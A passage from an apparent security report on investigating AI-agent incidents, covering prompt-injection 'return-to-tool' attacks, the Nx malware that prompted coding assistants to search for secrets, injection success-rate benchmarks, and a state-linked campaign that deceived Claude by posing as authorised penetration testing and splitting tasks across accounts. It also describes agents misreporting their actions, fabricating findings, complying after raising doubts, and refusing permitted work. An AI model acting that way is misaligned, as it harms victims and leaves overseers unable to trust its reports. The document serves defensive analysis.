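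The second of the six assumptions fails here. An analyst can correctly judge the purpose of the session's owner, but the harmful act served someone else's purpose. An analyst who suspected an insider would investigate an honest administrator. One who suspected a stolen account would reset the password, but the agents would be just as likely to follow the next planted ticket.

The assumption was never completely safe. In stored cross-site scripting, an older attack, someone leaves code in a web form and it runs in an administrator's browser when the administrator opens the page, so the logs point to the wrong person there too. But an analyst who finds the code can work out exactly what it does, and developers can prevent the attack by making the website display such text without running it. An agent, however, has to interpret a ticket's text to do its job, and the same text may have different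 effects on different runs.

### Agents with accounts of their own

One reply is that agents should have their own identities instead of borrowing their users'. Trend Micro, a security company that publishes AI research as TrendAI, examined agents that already had their own. Park's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* describes a pattern called "return-to-tool", in which planted text causes an agent to use its authorised tools against its principal. The name alludes to return-oriented programming, which builds an attack from fragments of code already in a program and is roughly living off the land on a very small scale.

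The company's researchers demonstrated the pattern on agents connected to databases. In one case, a support ticket led an agent to post authentication tokens in a public comment thread. In another, a ticket led an agent to encrypt every customer's email address with the database's own encryption feature, which amounts to ransomware without malware. In the third, text hidden in a passport image made an identity-checking agent leak other customers' records.

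Park insists that the first scenario is not hypothetical, but the evidence is a vulnerable database component with more than 100,000 downloads, which shows exposure, not theft. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* calls the attacks simulated. It also lists the models on which the encryption attack worked, all from 2024 and 2025 and well behind those available by late 2026. Newer models may refuse more often, but the logs would look much the same whenever one complied.

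In Park's opening scenario, the agent works under its own service account and within the privileges the company gave it. The audit log would therefore identify the agent correctly and, as Park points out, show it carrying out routine operations. A separate identity helps an investigator identify which agent acted, which is the easy part of investigating these cases.

The agent's own account of events may be worse than no account. In the encryption case, the agent encrypted the whole column of addresses but reported that it had updated the latest ticket's priority. An organisation that kept only such summaries would have a record of a harmless change.

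Giving an agent a separate identity can also increase the damage. ServiceNow lets customers run an agent as an "AI user" with fixed rights, which can exceed those of the person who starts it. Some tasks need this, but it also produces a confused deputy. TrendAI traces its attacks to a similar gap between an agent's broad access and the narrow access of the person whose text it processes. Logging the agent under its own name doesn't narrow that gap unless someone also cuts the agent's rights.

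### Signed delegation

A second proposal is to track how an agent got its authority. When a user starts an agent, the system can issue a token that records who authorised which agent to do what. A cryptographic signature makes any change to the token detectable. If the agent calls another agent, the system adds that step to the chain of authorisation.

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for a project. Its questions include whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, and what would count as strong authentication for an agent. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would make it possible to trace an action to the agent's identity and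 ultimately to the human who delegated the permission. It would adapt existing standards such as OAuth, which lets an application act for a user without the user's password.

In Costello's test, that chain would run from the record-management agent to the categorising agent and then to the administrator, and every link would be genuine. It would stop at the administrator because it traces authority, and the attacker had no authority over the protected ticket. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says that OAuth and similar standards fit agents poorly because they assume predictable software and a single authenticated principal.

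Signed delegation would still be useful if the tokens were narrow. A token for categorising one ticket would not cover reading a different one, so the system could refuse the step or at least record that the agent had exceeded its task. AppOmni recommends a related check, which compares the original task with the tools the agents used. A mismatch suggests that something diverted the agent, though it does not show who was responsible. The check weakens as the task gets broader. If an administrator asks an agent to clear the whole backlog, almost any change to any ticket could be part of the job.

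By late 2026 several products recorded parts of this chain. Snowflake's *New agent_type column in QUERY_HISTORY views* (2026) announced in July that the data company's logs would show what type of agent had made a query. Snowflake's *Agent identity* adds that customers can also attribute a query to the user the agent was acting for. The monitoring company Datadog records the agent and, where applicable, the person who authorised it, although its *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* warns that coverage varies by agent and type of action. Workday's *Agent Security* describes a report in the company's business software that separates actions taken "by" a user from those taken "on behalf of" one. In September, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) described Nvidia's new platform for agent safety, which combines software controls on identity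 and authority with optional hardware monitoring.

Records like these would show the forum customers who or what changed a record. But they describe only the agent and the user who authorised it, not the person who wrote a planted ticket. Standards work was also at an early stage. NIST followed its concept paper with a series of blog posts, which began in August with *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), on why agents need a strong identity foundation. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared at the end of October.

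### Recording where an instruction came from

The third proposal, from TrendAI, is to log every tool call with its full input and output, the time, and the content that triggered it. Database logs lack that last item, and the software that connects agents to their tools may not record it unless configured to. In Costello's test, such a log would have preserved the planted description beside the change it caused, and the ticket's history would have shown who wrote the description.

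There is little doubt about what triggered a call when an agent has read one ticket, but the trigger is harder to identify when it has read fifty documents. Software can record all fifty, but the model processed them as a single sequence, and an ordinary log doesn't mark which passage led to the call. An investigator would have to look for text that matches the action, which will often work because an instruction to copy a ticket is easy to recognize, but they would still be inferring which text caused the call.

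CaMeL, a design that the Frontier Model Forum describes, avoids some of this guesswork. It turns the user's request into a program in a restricted language, and the software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from and enforces rules on its use. But the record is accurate only if the system correctly separates the user's request from everything else. In an attack like SearchLeak, where the attacker's words replaced the employee's question, the record would list the employee as the source of those words.

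Even a correct record identifies only an account or an address. If the planted ticket came from an employee's stolen account, the investigator still has to find out who stole it, using the older methods of reading logins and sessions.

Where an instruction came from has begun to matter for official reporting too. In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits set for it. An action is uninstructed only if neither the organisation running the agent nor an adversary directed it. The same change to a record could therefore be a control incident or an ordinary attack, depending on whether somebody had planted the text.

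Nobody seems to have published a test of whether investigators can use any of these records to find the source of an instruction. TrendAI describes how its recommended layers would respond to the encryption attack, but that description is not a test. The AI Agent Index found no third-party testing of ServiceNow's agents. Researchers could run a fair test by giving investigators logs from cases where an outsider planted text, an employee misused an agent, or an agent went wrong unprompted, and counting how often the investigators identified which had happened.

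## The Nx malware: the same instructions, different results

Nx is a free tool that programmers use to build and test software. On 26 August 2025, someone published versions containing malware that ran as soon as a programmer installed them. Many of the affected machines had an AI coding assistant, a program that reads files and runs commands at the programmer's request. The malware prompted the assistant to search the machine for files that might hold secrets. The attack became known as "s1ngularity", after the online repositories where it published stolen data. Because it used a handful of differently worded prompts on a great many machines, it shows how much the results of one prompt can vary.

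### A conventional way in

The project's security advisory, reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c nx*, attributes the break-in to an automated workflow on GitHub, where Nx keeps its code, though some accounts attribute it to phishing. The workflow checked the titles of changes proposed by outsiders, and it could execute part of a title as a command. This was a repairable flaw of the same kind as SQL injection, and the Nx team had tried to remove it. According to *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, by the security company Safety, the team added the workflow on 21 August, a researcher publicly pointed out the flaw that evening, and the team withdrew the workflow the next day. But an older branch apparently still contained it. On 24 August the attacker used the flaw to steal the credential Nx uses to publish its packages.

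Two days later the attacker used that credential to publish malicious versions of eight packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software. Strumpflohner, writing for the Nx team in *S1ngularity*, reports that these versions were online for four hours. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, counts until the team cut off the compromised account, which gives just over five hours. According to the advisory, two of the eight packages stayed up for almost twelve hours.

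Ordinary code in the malware collected credentials for GitHub and npm. It then created a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and uploaded the data there. This part was living off the land in the older sense. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, suggests that the attacker chose this method to avoid setting up servers. The malware used a model only to search for further files.

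Wiz counts over 1,700 users whose secrets became public and over 2,000 distinct, working secrets. In a second phase, attackers used stolen GitHub credentials to expose more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts, two thirds of which belonged to organisations. Almost 90% of the stolen GitHub credentials still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the first set of repositories. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025) gives the attack a severity score of 9.6 out of 10, and its one-sentence summary doesn't mention AI.

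### What the assistants did on victims' machines

Wiz collected the published data of more than a thousand victims and worked out how far the AI search had got in each case. About half of the victims had at least one of the three assistants the malware looked for. Most of those had Anthropic's Claude, while about 15% of all victims had Google's Gemini and 5% had Amazon's Q. Some of these assistants were useless to the attacker because their owners had run out of credit or never finished setting them up.

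Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests that reached it. Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. But almost a quarter of the Gemini runs failed because a default setting confined the assistant to its working folder. Many assistants of all three kinds complied but searched only Nx's own folder, so the malware repeatedly uploaded the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

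Wiz found uploaded files in 250 cases and judges that the AI step succeeded in less than a quarter of all cases. The roughly 20,000 files contained fewer than 100 distinct secrets that still worked, mostly for AI services and cloud platforms. The attacker first looked for cryptocurrency wallets, but Wiz saw no sign that this produced anything. The ordinary code was far more productive, and the attack would have been nearly as harmful without the AI assistants.

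These figures come from real victims, which makes them valuable but hard to interpret. The attacker reworded the request several times during the evening, and the victims had different assistants, settings and files. Wiz can show that the results varied, but any of these differences might explain why.

### The same request on one Mac

*Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* (McCarty, 2025) removed some of them. McCarty, head of research at Safety, examined 11 of the 19 malicious releases and found four versions of the request, which the attacker had published over about two hours. McCarty then switched off the approval steps in Claude and Gemini, as the malware had, gave each version to both on the same isolated Mac, and repeated at least some of the runs.

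| Version of the request | Gemini's success rate | Claude's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 0% |
| Second | 50% | 100% |
| Third | 0% | 20% |
| Fourth | 50% | 50% |

The percentages are rough. The 20% comes from ten runs, two of which worked, but McCarty doesn't give the number of runs behind most of the others. Gemini's result for the second version seems to come from two runs, one that listed nothing and one that listed 408,000 files. For the fourth version, McCarty describes five Gemini runs, two of which produced a file in the right place, which would be 40%. Success also means only that the assistant produced a list. McCarty describes the entries as files with potential credentials, but most of the 408,000 files Gemini listed are ordinary text files.

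Even so, rounding can't explain the differences between the assistants. Claude refused the first version every time, and Gemini carried it out every time. The second version gave a false reason for the search, and Claude then complied in every run and listed 181,071 files. Wiz, however, links the wording of that version to more refusals by the victims' assistants. The vendors' models may have changed in the two weeks between the attack and McCarty's article, or the victims' settings may have mattered, but the disagreement is a reason not to predict a model's response from the wording alone.

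McCarty counts two kinds of failure together. Claude refused the first version because of the task it described. With the third version, both assistants usually stayed in the empty folder where McCarty had started them and reported finding nothing. Many victims ran Nx from a folder full of their own code, so a run that failed this way on McCarty's Mac could have found passwords on their computers.

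The variation sometimes helped the attacker. When Gemini initially tried to carry out the first version, its search command failed on a Mac, so it wrote another that worked. A conventional script with the same mistake would have stopped there.

### A tool that can refuse

The fourth assumption behind the 2024 guidance was that a tool given the same input does the same thing. The Windows backup features that Volt Typhoon used to copy an account database worked the same way each time. But when Claude received the third version of the Nx request ten times on the same machine, it carried it out twice. A model normally chooses each token partly at random from the likely candidates. An early difference can lead to a different tool call and a different result, so two runs can differ more with every step. A defender who has recorded one run therefore can't list what the others will do, which makes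 it harder to write signatures or set baselines.

The tests also contradict the sixth assumption, that the tool takes no part in the decision. Claude's refusal depended on the apparent purpose of the request. Operating systems also refuse commands, but they do so by applying written rules about which account may do what, and the account and its permissions were identical in all of McCarty's runs. The assistant also chose where to look when a request didn't specify. With the approval step switched off, the model's response was one of the few controls left. It is harder to say how far a model that complies is deceived or complicit, and a later attack raises that question more sharply.

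Oesch and colleagues had considered the same problem from the attacker's side in *Living Off the LLM*. They point out that malware relying on a victim's model can't choose the model, and that models differ in what they refuse. They sort computers into those with no local model, those whose model has strong safety training, those whose model has weak safety training, and those with an "uncensored" model, whose safety training someone has deliberately removed. Attackers can't use this method on the first group, and they don't need to persuade the models in the last.

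In their own test, the researchers made only a handful of requests to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that runs on an ordinary computer. It wrote a program that lists files when asked. It refused a malicious request, but complied once they reworded it. They nevertheless recommend that organisations treat a model's safety training as a security feature and uncensored models as a security risk. Their test is too small to show how much protection safety training gives, but Wiz's figures suggest it gives some. The researchers also expect attackers to include ordinary code as a fallback in case the model refuses. The Nx attacker used ordinary code from the start for the most valuable credentials.

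Newer models still comply with some malicious requests. Anthropic's September 2026 system card, its report on testing a new model, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious requests, such as for help with malware, ten times each in its coding tool. Without the further safeguards that Anthropic's products may add, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time and an earlier model, Opus 5, refused 83.6%. Mythos 5.1 also helped with 98.4% of permitted security tasks, so it was not simply refusing anything to do with hacking. At these refusal rates, an attacker who reached hundreds of machines could still expect the model to comply on some of them.

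### From one attempt to many

A little probability shows how quickly such chances add up. Suppose an attack works with probability p each time, and each attempt is independent, meaning that the outcome of one tells nothing about the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

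If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker has about an 18% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and about 87% in 100. Attempts can take little effort. In Anthropic's example, an attacker sends one malicious email to a thousand inboxes, and it could affect every agent that summarises it.

Real attempts are rarely independent, mainly because targets differ. Suppose attempts succeed 4% of the time against half of the possible targets and never against the other half. The average success rate is still 2%. But an attacker who picks one target and tries 100 times has only about a 49% chance of success, because repeated attempts don't help against half of the targets. Whenever the probability varies between targets, applying the formula to the average overestimates the chance of success.

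Other effects can make the risk lower or higher than the formula predicts. Sending the same text again may fail for the same reason as before, so the second attempt adds less risk than the first. Attackers who see the result can improve the text, which makes later attempts more likely to work than the formula assumes. Defenders may notice the early attempts and block the rest. The formula helps explain why a low success rate is not reassuring, but only measurements show how fast the risk grows.

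### Measured success rates

Most of those measurements concern indirect prompt injection, whereas malware already on the machine sent the Nx request to the assistant as if the user had written it. The rates below are therefore weak evidence of how often the Nx request would work today. They do show how the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an agent does what the attacker wanted, changes with the model and the number of tries.

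*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered tool calls, coding and computer use, in which an agent operates a graphical screen. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers also released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, but on none of the closed models. This supports what Oesch and colleagues expected about attacks on an unknown model.

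*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier, larger competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded over 62,000 times. On average, indirect injections worked 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. The organisers then tested a selected set of attacks, and most models failed in nearly every case within ten tries. That result applies to the models of 2025. By July 2026 Anthropic had stopped reporting the benchmark named after the challenge, because its models had been at or near the top score for several releases.

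Averages from competitions need careful interpretation. Participants submit rough first ideas as well as finished attacks, so the success rate per attempt understates what a polished attack can do. Unlike many real attackers, participants are also practised and have time to experiment.

The system cards use a more controlled design. In the July 2026 card on Opus 5, Anthropic reported results on 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Gray Swan, the security company behind the 2026 competition, built the benchmark with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers, and chose attacks that had worked on more than one model. The September card used 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Both cards estimate the chance that an attacker finds at least one working attack within a given number of tries.

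Two earlier results cover longer series of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for Opus 4.5 from November 2025. VentureBeat reports on the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, which includes a computer-use test of up to 200 attempts. The last column below applies the formula to the single-attempt rate to show what would have happened if the attempts had been independent and the targets alike.

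| Model and test | One attempt | Many attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, February 2026 | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |
| Opus 5, September 2026 | 0.4% | 4.8% in 15 | 6% |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 0.1% | 1.0% in 15 | 1.5% |

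In every row, the measured risk grows with more attempts, but more slowly than the formula predicts. For Opus 4.5, it was more than thirteen times as high after 100 attempts as after one. The rows aren't a fair ranking because the attacks and scenarios changed between tests.

Another test in the July card shows where the difference comes from. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.56% of all attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have broken about 27 scenarios, but it broke only 13. The successes were concentrated in the scenarios where the model was weak, and the others withstood all 200 attempts.

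The type of task matters as much as the number of tries. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but the same system card shows that it often failed to resist them in computer use. Fable 5.1 gave way within 15 attempts in 4.1% of computer-use cases, 0.3% of coding cases and no ordinary tool-use cases. To know its own risk, an organisation needs the figure for the kind of work its agent does.

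Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures, and its own models perform best in them. The September card reports 9.2% within 15 attempts for the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this comparison, but Gray Swan ran the September tests, a Claude model also ranked first in the 2026 competition, and the same card includes much less flattering results.

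### Who gains from the variation

An unreliable tool is mostly a nuisance to an attacker. The Nx attacker published four versions of the request in about two hours, and McCarty concludes that this was in effect testing on live victims. Unreliability is a bigger problem in long tasks. If each of ten steps works 90% of the time and a single failure ends the attack, the attack succeeds only about 35% of the time. An agent can often repeat a failed step, as Gemini did with its search command, so the loss is smaller in practice. But an attacker who has a single target and must not be noticed can't count on a model that may refuse or search an empty folder.

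The Nx attacker didn't have that problem. A thief who will take anybody's secrets cares about the total number of successes. A method that works on one machine in five yields an average of 200 successes from 1,000 machines, whether or not the attempts are independent. The failures cost the attacker little, because the assistants ran on the victims' accounts.

Repetition also gives defenders more chances. If each attempt has a 2% chance of exposing the attack, defenders have the same 87% chance of at least one warning in 100 attempts. If success and exposure are equally likely on each attempt, the attacker has only about an even chance of succeeding first. Anthropic describes its tests as generous to the attacker because real attackers who try many times are more likely to be caught. In the Nx case, a member of the public warned the team about two hours after the first malicious release, according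 to Kurmi's timeline. Nothing connects that warning to the AI search in particular, and many people had installed the packages by then.

The variation is a bigger problem for anyone who has to decide whether an agent is safe. When McCarty first gave Claude the third version of the request, Claude found no files. On the second run, it listed 587. A tester who stopped after the first run would have recorded the request as harmless. At the 20% rate McCarty later measured, a tester would miss the danger 80% of the time with one run, and still about 11% of the time with ten.

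A longer series of failed attacks is better evidence, but its strength depends on how varied the attempts were. For the September card, Anthropic ran 110 browser scenarios ten times each against Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards on, and no attack succeeded. If the 1,100 attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.27% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. If the ten attempts at each scenario always succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to 110 attempts, and the corresponding rate would be about 2.7%. Both calculations apply only to attacks like those in the test, which red-teamers had developed against an older model.

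The choice of attacker can greatly change the measured success rate. In July, automated attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.56% of attempts across the 40 coding scenarios. In September, Anthropic reported 2.68% for what appears to be the same attacker and scenarios, this time with a feature of the live service that passes requests resembling hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts, with at least one success in each of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic regards this as a stress test rather than a forecast, because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios and a real one wouldn't know the target so well. That is a fair objection, but it also applies to the 0.56% figure, because the earlier attacker had trained on those scenarios too.

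The switch between models creates a further difficulty. In the first of the September coding tests, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of those cases and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 handled itself. Oesch and colleagues had in effect warned attackers' planners that they can't choose the victim's model. Here the customer couldn't fully choose it either, and a test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed every successful attack.

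The results also go out of date quickly. By November 2026, Anthropic had released the next version, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had reviewed a new system card with its own section on prompt injection.

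## The espionage campaign of 2025: an operator that was lied to

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsors it. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of successful intrusions that Anthropic confirmed. In the ten days after noticing the activity, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign, banned the accounts and notified the organisations affected.

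This was not living off the land in the strict sense, because the model ran on the attackers' side. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes Claude Code running on a machine set up for security testing and connected to free, widely used testing tools. The victims had installed none of this software. Some of the activity inside their networks would still have resembled Volt Typhoon's, since the attackers moved between systems with stolen credentials. But the campaign belongs here mainly because the attackers lied to Claude about the purpose of its work. Claude chose and ran most of the steps in whole intrusions, whereas the AI assistant in the Nx attack handled one search.

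### What the people did and what Claude did

People picked the targets and built a software framework that split each attack into tasks, handed them to separate instances of Claude, tracked progress and combined the results. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Once inside, it tested what each stolen credential gave access to, searched databases, sorted the contents by intelligence value and documented the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

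The framework paused for people to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In the blog post accompanying the report, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The report includes two examples with times.

| Work | Claude | People |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
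| Extracting and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second. The blog post originally said thousands per second, which Anthropic corrected a day later. Even the corrected rate is far too fast for a person typing commands. But any one victim may have seen a much lower rate, because Claude was working on several targets at once. Anthropic doesn't break the rate down by target.

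Analysts, at least at Anthropic, could still learn something about the people behind the campaign from its timing. In sworn testimony to Congress in December 2025, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, said the attackers kept to the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks, and observed national holidays (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

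### Two ways to mislead a model

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the attackers had to get around that training. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and said that Claude was taking part in defensive testing. In the blog post's version, they told Claude that it worked for such a firm itself.

The lie was plausible because authorised testing is a real job that looks almost exactly like an attack. Testers scan networks, exploit weaknesses and try stolen passwords on other people's systems. The owner's permission separates them from intruders, but a command looks the same with or without it.

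The attackers also divided the work. An instance of Claude might be asked only to scan for weaknesses or check whether a credential worked, and each task looked legitimate by itself. Graham testified that the attackers spread these tasks over many accounts. Anyone at Anthropic reviewing a single account would therefore have seen only a fragment. Earlier cases showed that a defender who checks each step of a tool chain separately can miss an attack, and in this campaign the operator could miss it for the same reason.

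Dividing the work can't be the whole explanation, though. The report also describes Claude tracking operations over several days and documenting the complete progress of an attack. An instance with that much material had a fairly full picture of what was happening, but it had no way to know that the owner had never agreed, so the false claim probably mattered more at that stage.

Even that claim should have become less convincing as the work went on. In the database example, Claude created a hidden account for later access and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Authorised testers sometimes plant a backdoor or copy a little data to prove that they could, but they have little reason to sort a client's data that way. Anthropic did not publish the transcripts, so outsiders can't tell how the attackers explained these tasks or whether any instance of Claude questioned them.

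### What a human tester could have checked

A manager at a security firm who secretly worked for a foreign government could deceive a human employee too, but it would take more effort. Before a test, the employee would expect a signed authorisation naming the client, the systems and the dates, and could telephone the client to confirm it. They would know who pays them and remember last week's job. They could talk to the colleague doing the other half of the work, and might wonder why the client's data was going to an unfamiliar server.

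Claude had only the conversation and its tools' output to go on. A forged authorisation would have looked much like a real one, and a web search would rarely help because companies don't usually announce security tests. Separate instances had information about each other's work only if the framework supplied it. If one refused, the attackers could start another that had no record of the first attempt. An employee who had refused would remember the request and might warn others.

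An agent that can't check claims will also reject some true ones. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a series of experiments on how agents behave under attack, a researcher emailed an agent and asked it to forge an email's sender address. The agent refused, and kept refusing after the researchers explained that the exercise was permitted and would hurt nobody. Their assurances were broadly true but failed, while GTG-1002's false ones worked. The requests were too different to show which agent was more careful, but neither agent could easily have found out the truth. Making a model more suspicious would stop some impostors but also turn away honest testers.

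One remedy is for the provider to verify users outside the conversation instead of relying on what they claim in a prompt. By June 2026, Anthropic was routing riskier requests that could serve either attack or defence through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets defensive practitioners keep using its models for such work. Such verification is weaker than the human tester's signed authorisation, because knowing that a customer is a real tester doesn't show that a particular target has agreed to a test.

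### Results that Claude made up

The attackers couldn't fully trust Claude either. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check every result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Nothing in the report suggests that Claude made these errors to obstruct anyone, and models make the same mistakes in honest work. The errors could still help a defender, because trying an invented password on a real system causes a failed login, which the 2024 guidance tells defenders to look for.

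A defender can also supply the false information. *ATOBench* (2026) tested how deceptive responses from a target affect agents doing penetration testing, the authorised search for exploitable flaws. It compared 225 matched pairs of runs on five model set-ups. With SQL injection flaws, the deceptive responses led to a median of 14 extra actions and 9 extra repetitions, and none of the set-ups recovered a properly supported finding.

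That is encouraging for defenders, but the flaw was still there, and an intruder may need less proof of it than a tester writing a report. The agents also kept probing, so a defender who confuses an attacking agent may get more traffic from it before it gives up.

### From unaware to reporting

Calling an agent "compromised" explains little about its role. An agent may do harm because it lacks information, because somebody lied to it, or despite having information that should have stopped it. These descriptions concern the information the agent had and what it did next, so they don't require a view on whether models have beliefs or a conscience.

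A breach of Mexican government agencies shows why two categories aren't enough. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Claude initially warned the attacker about malicious intent but eventually complied, executing thousands of commands on government networks. It still refused some demands after the intrusion was under way. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* adds that the attacker posed as a bug bounty tester, someone paid to find flaws. An honest tester has little reason to delete logs or stay hidden, and Claude identified requests to do so as red flags before it eventually helped.

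| Part | What the agent does | Public case |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Acts without information that shows the harm | Copilot in EchoLeak, as far as the published accounts show; instances given one isolated task in GTG-1002 |
| Deceived | Does harm because of a false account of the situation | Claude in GTG-1002, when the attackers presented the attack as a test |
| Suspicious but compliant | Raises a doubt and then continues | Claude in the Mexican breach |
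| Complicit | Continues although its own information shows that the act is unauthorised or harmful | No clear case among these intrusions |
| Refusing | Declines the task | Claude with the first version of the Nx request; the agent in *Agents of Chaos* |
| Reporting | Tells someone who can intervene | No case among these intrusions |

The same model can appear in several rows of the table, sometimes within one attack. The placement of GTG-1002 depends on Anthropic's account of how the attackers misled Claude. If an instance of Claude had enough information to recognize the deception when it ranked the stolen data, that instance belongs further down the table.

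A deceived agent and a complicit one need different remedies. A deceived agent would have stopped if it had known the truth, so it helps to give it better information or a way to check what people tell it. A complicit agent already has the information, so its developer has to change how the model responds, or someone has to limit what it can do.

A developer with the transcripts could test whether the lie made the difference by rerunning the task and adding only a reliable statement that the owner had not agreed to any test. If the agent now stopped, the lie had probably made the difference, but if it carried on, the lie had not been necessary. Because models vary from run to run, the developer would need to repeat both versions many times and compare how often the agent stopped.

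The boundary between deception and complicity is hardest to draw when an agent has voiced a doubt. If the attacker answers with a new, plausible lie, the agent is still deceived, but if the attacker keeps asking until the agent gives in, that is closer to complicity. An Anthropic representative cited in Claims Journal described continuous probing until the attacker got past Claude's safeguards. That suggests persistence, but the published accounts don't show what finally changed Claude's response.

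The closest thing to a clear case of complicity is a propaganda operation tied to Russian state media, described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user then told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. If Claude did so, as the account implies, the information it had included its own warning that those claims were unverified.

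Transcripts may not settle the matter either. Willison quotes the UK's AI Security Institute on a July 2026 test in which agents acted against real people and organisations. Although the institute ran the test itself, it was uncertain how far the model had recognised that the people were real.

Deception also complicates the second of the six assumptions, that a session belongs to someone whose purpose can be judged. In the ServiceNow test, the person with the harmful purpose was absent from the session. In GTG-1002, an analyst who obtained Claude's transcripts might find a consistent record of someone carrying out a security test, because that is what the attackers had told Claude. The transcripts could accurately record why Claude acted even though Claude was wrong about the attack's purpose.

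### What use is an operator that may object?

The Nx tests showed that a model may refuse a request because of its apparent purpose. Whether the refusal helps a defender depends largely on who receives it.

When an attacker runs the agent, the agent's objections go to the attacker. In Mexico, Claude's warning reached only someone who already knew about the attack, and according to Security Affairs, the attackers turned to ChatGPT when Claude stopped being helpful. Anthropic describes a similar case from a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, in which Claude refused to name real people as militants and the user attributed the story to anonymous sources instead. A refusal can delay an attacker or remove the worst part of a plan without alerting anyone else.

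The model's provider can use these signs better than the victim can, because it sees requests from many accounts. Anthropic's detection systems, rather than a report from Claude, led to the investigation of GTG-1002. Graham said this happened within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. No outside company had a comparable view of how Volt Typhoon used its tools.

An attacker can avoid that scrutiny by running a model on its own hardware. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that GTG-1002 hadn't done so and suggested that the group wanted publicity (reported in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). Graham's simpler explanation was that the American model was better. There is little public evidence for either explanation, but if Graham is right, attackers will have less reason to accept the scrutiny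 as other models improve.

An organisation has more options with its own agents because it can send their refusals and warnings to the security team instead of leaving them in a chat window. It can also let an agent pause a task until someone has looked at it. It has to decide, too, what an agent may do about a problem it finds. In August 2026 Willison discussed an attack on Claude Code. In a few runs, Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the harmful program, but the product's automatic safety check, which had allowed the program to start, blocked the command.

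Giving agents more freedom to intervene has its own risks, because an attacker who can convince an agent that an attack is a test may also be able to convince it that an ordinary program is an attack. It would be safer to let the agent raise alarms freely but require separate confirmation before it shuts down anything important.

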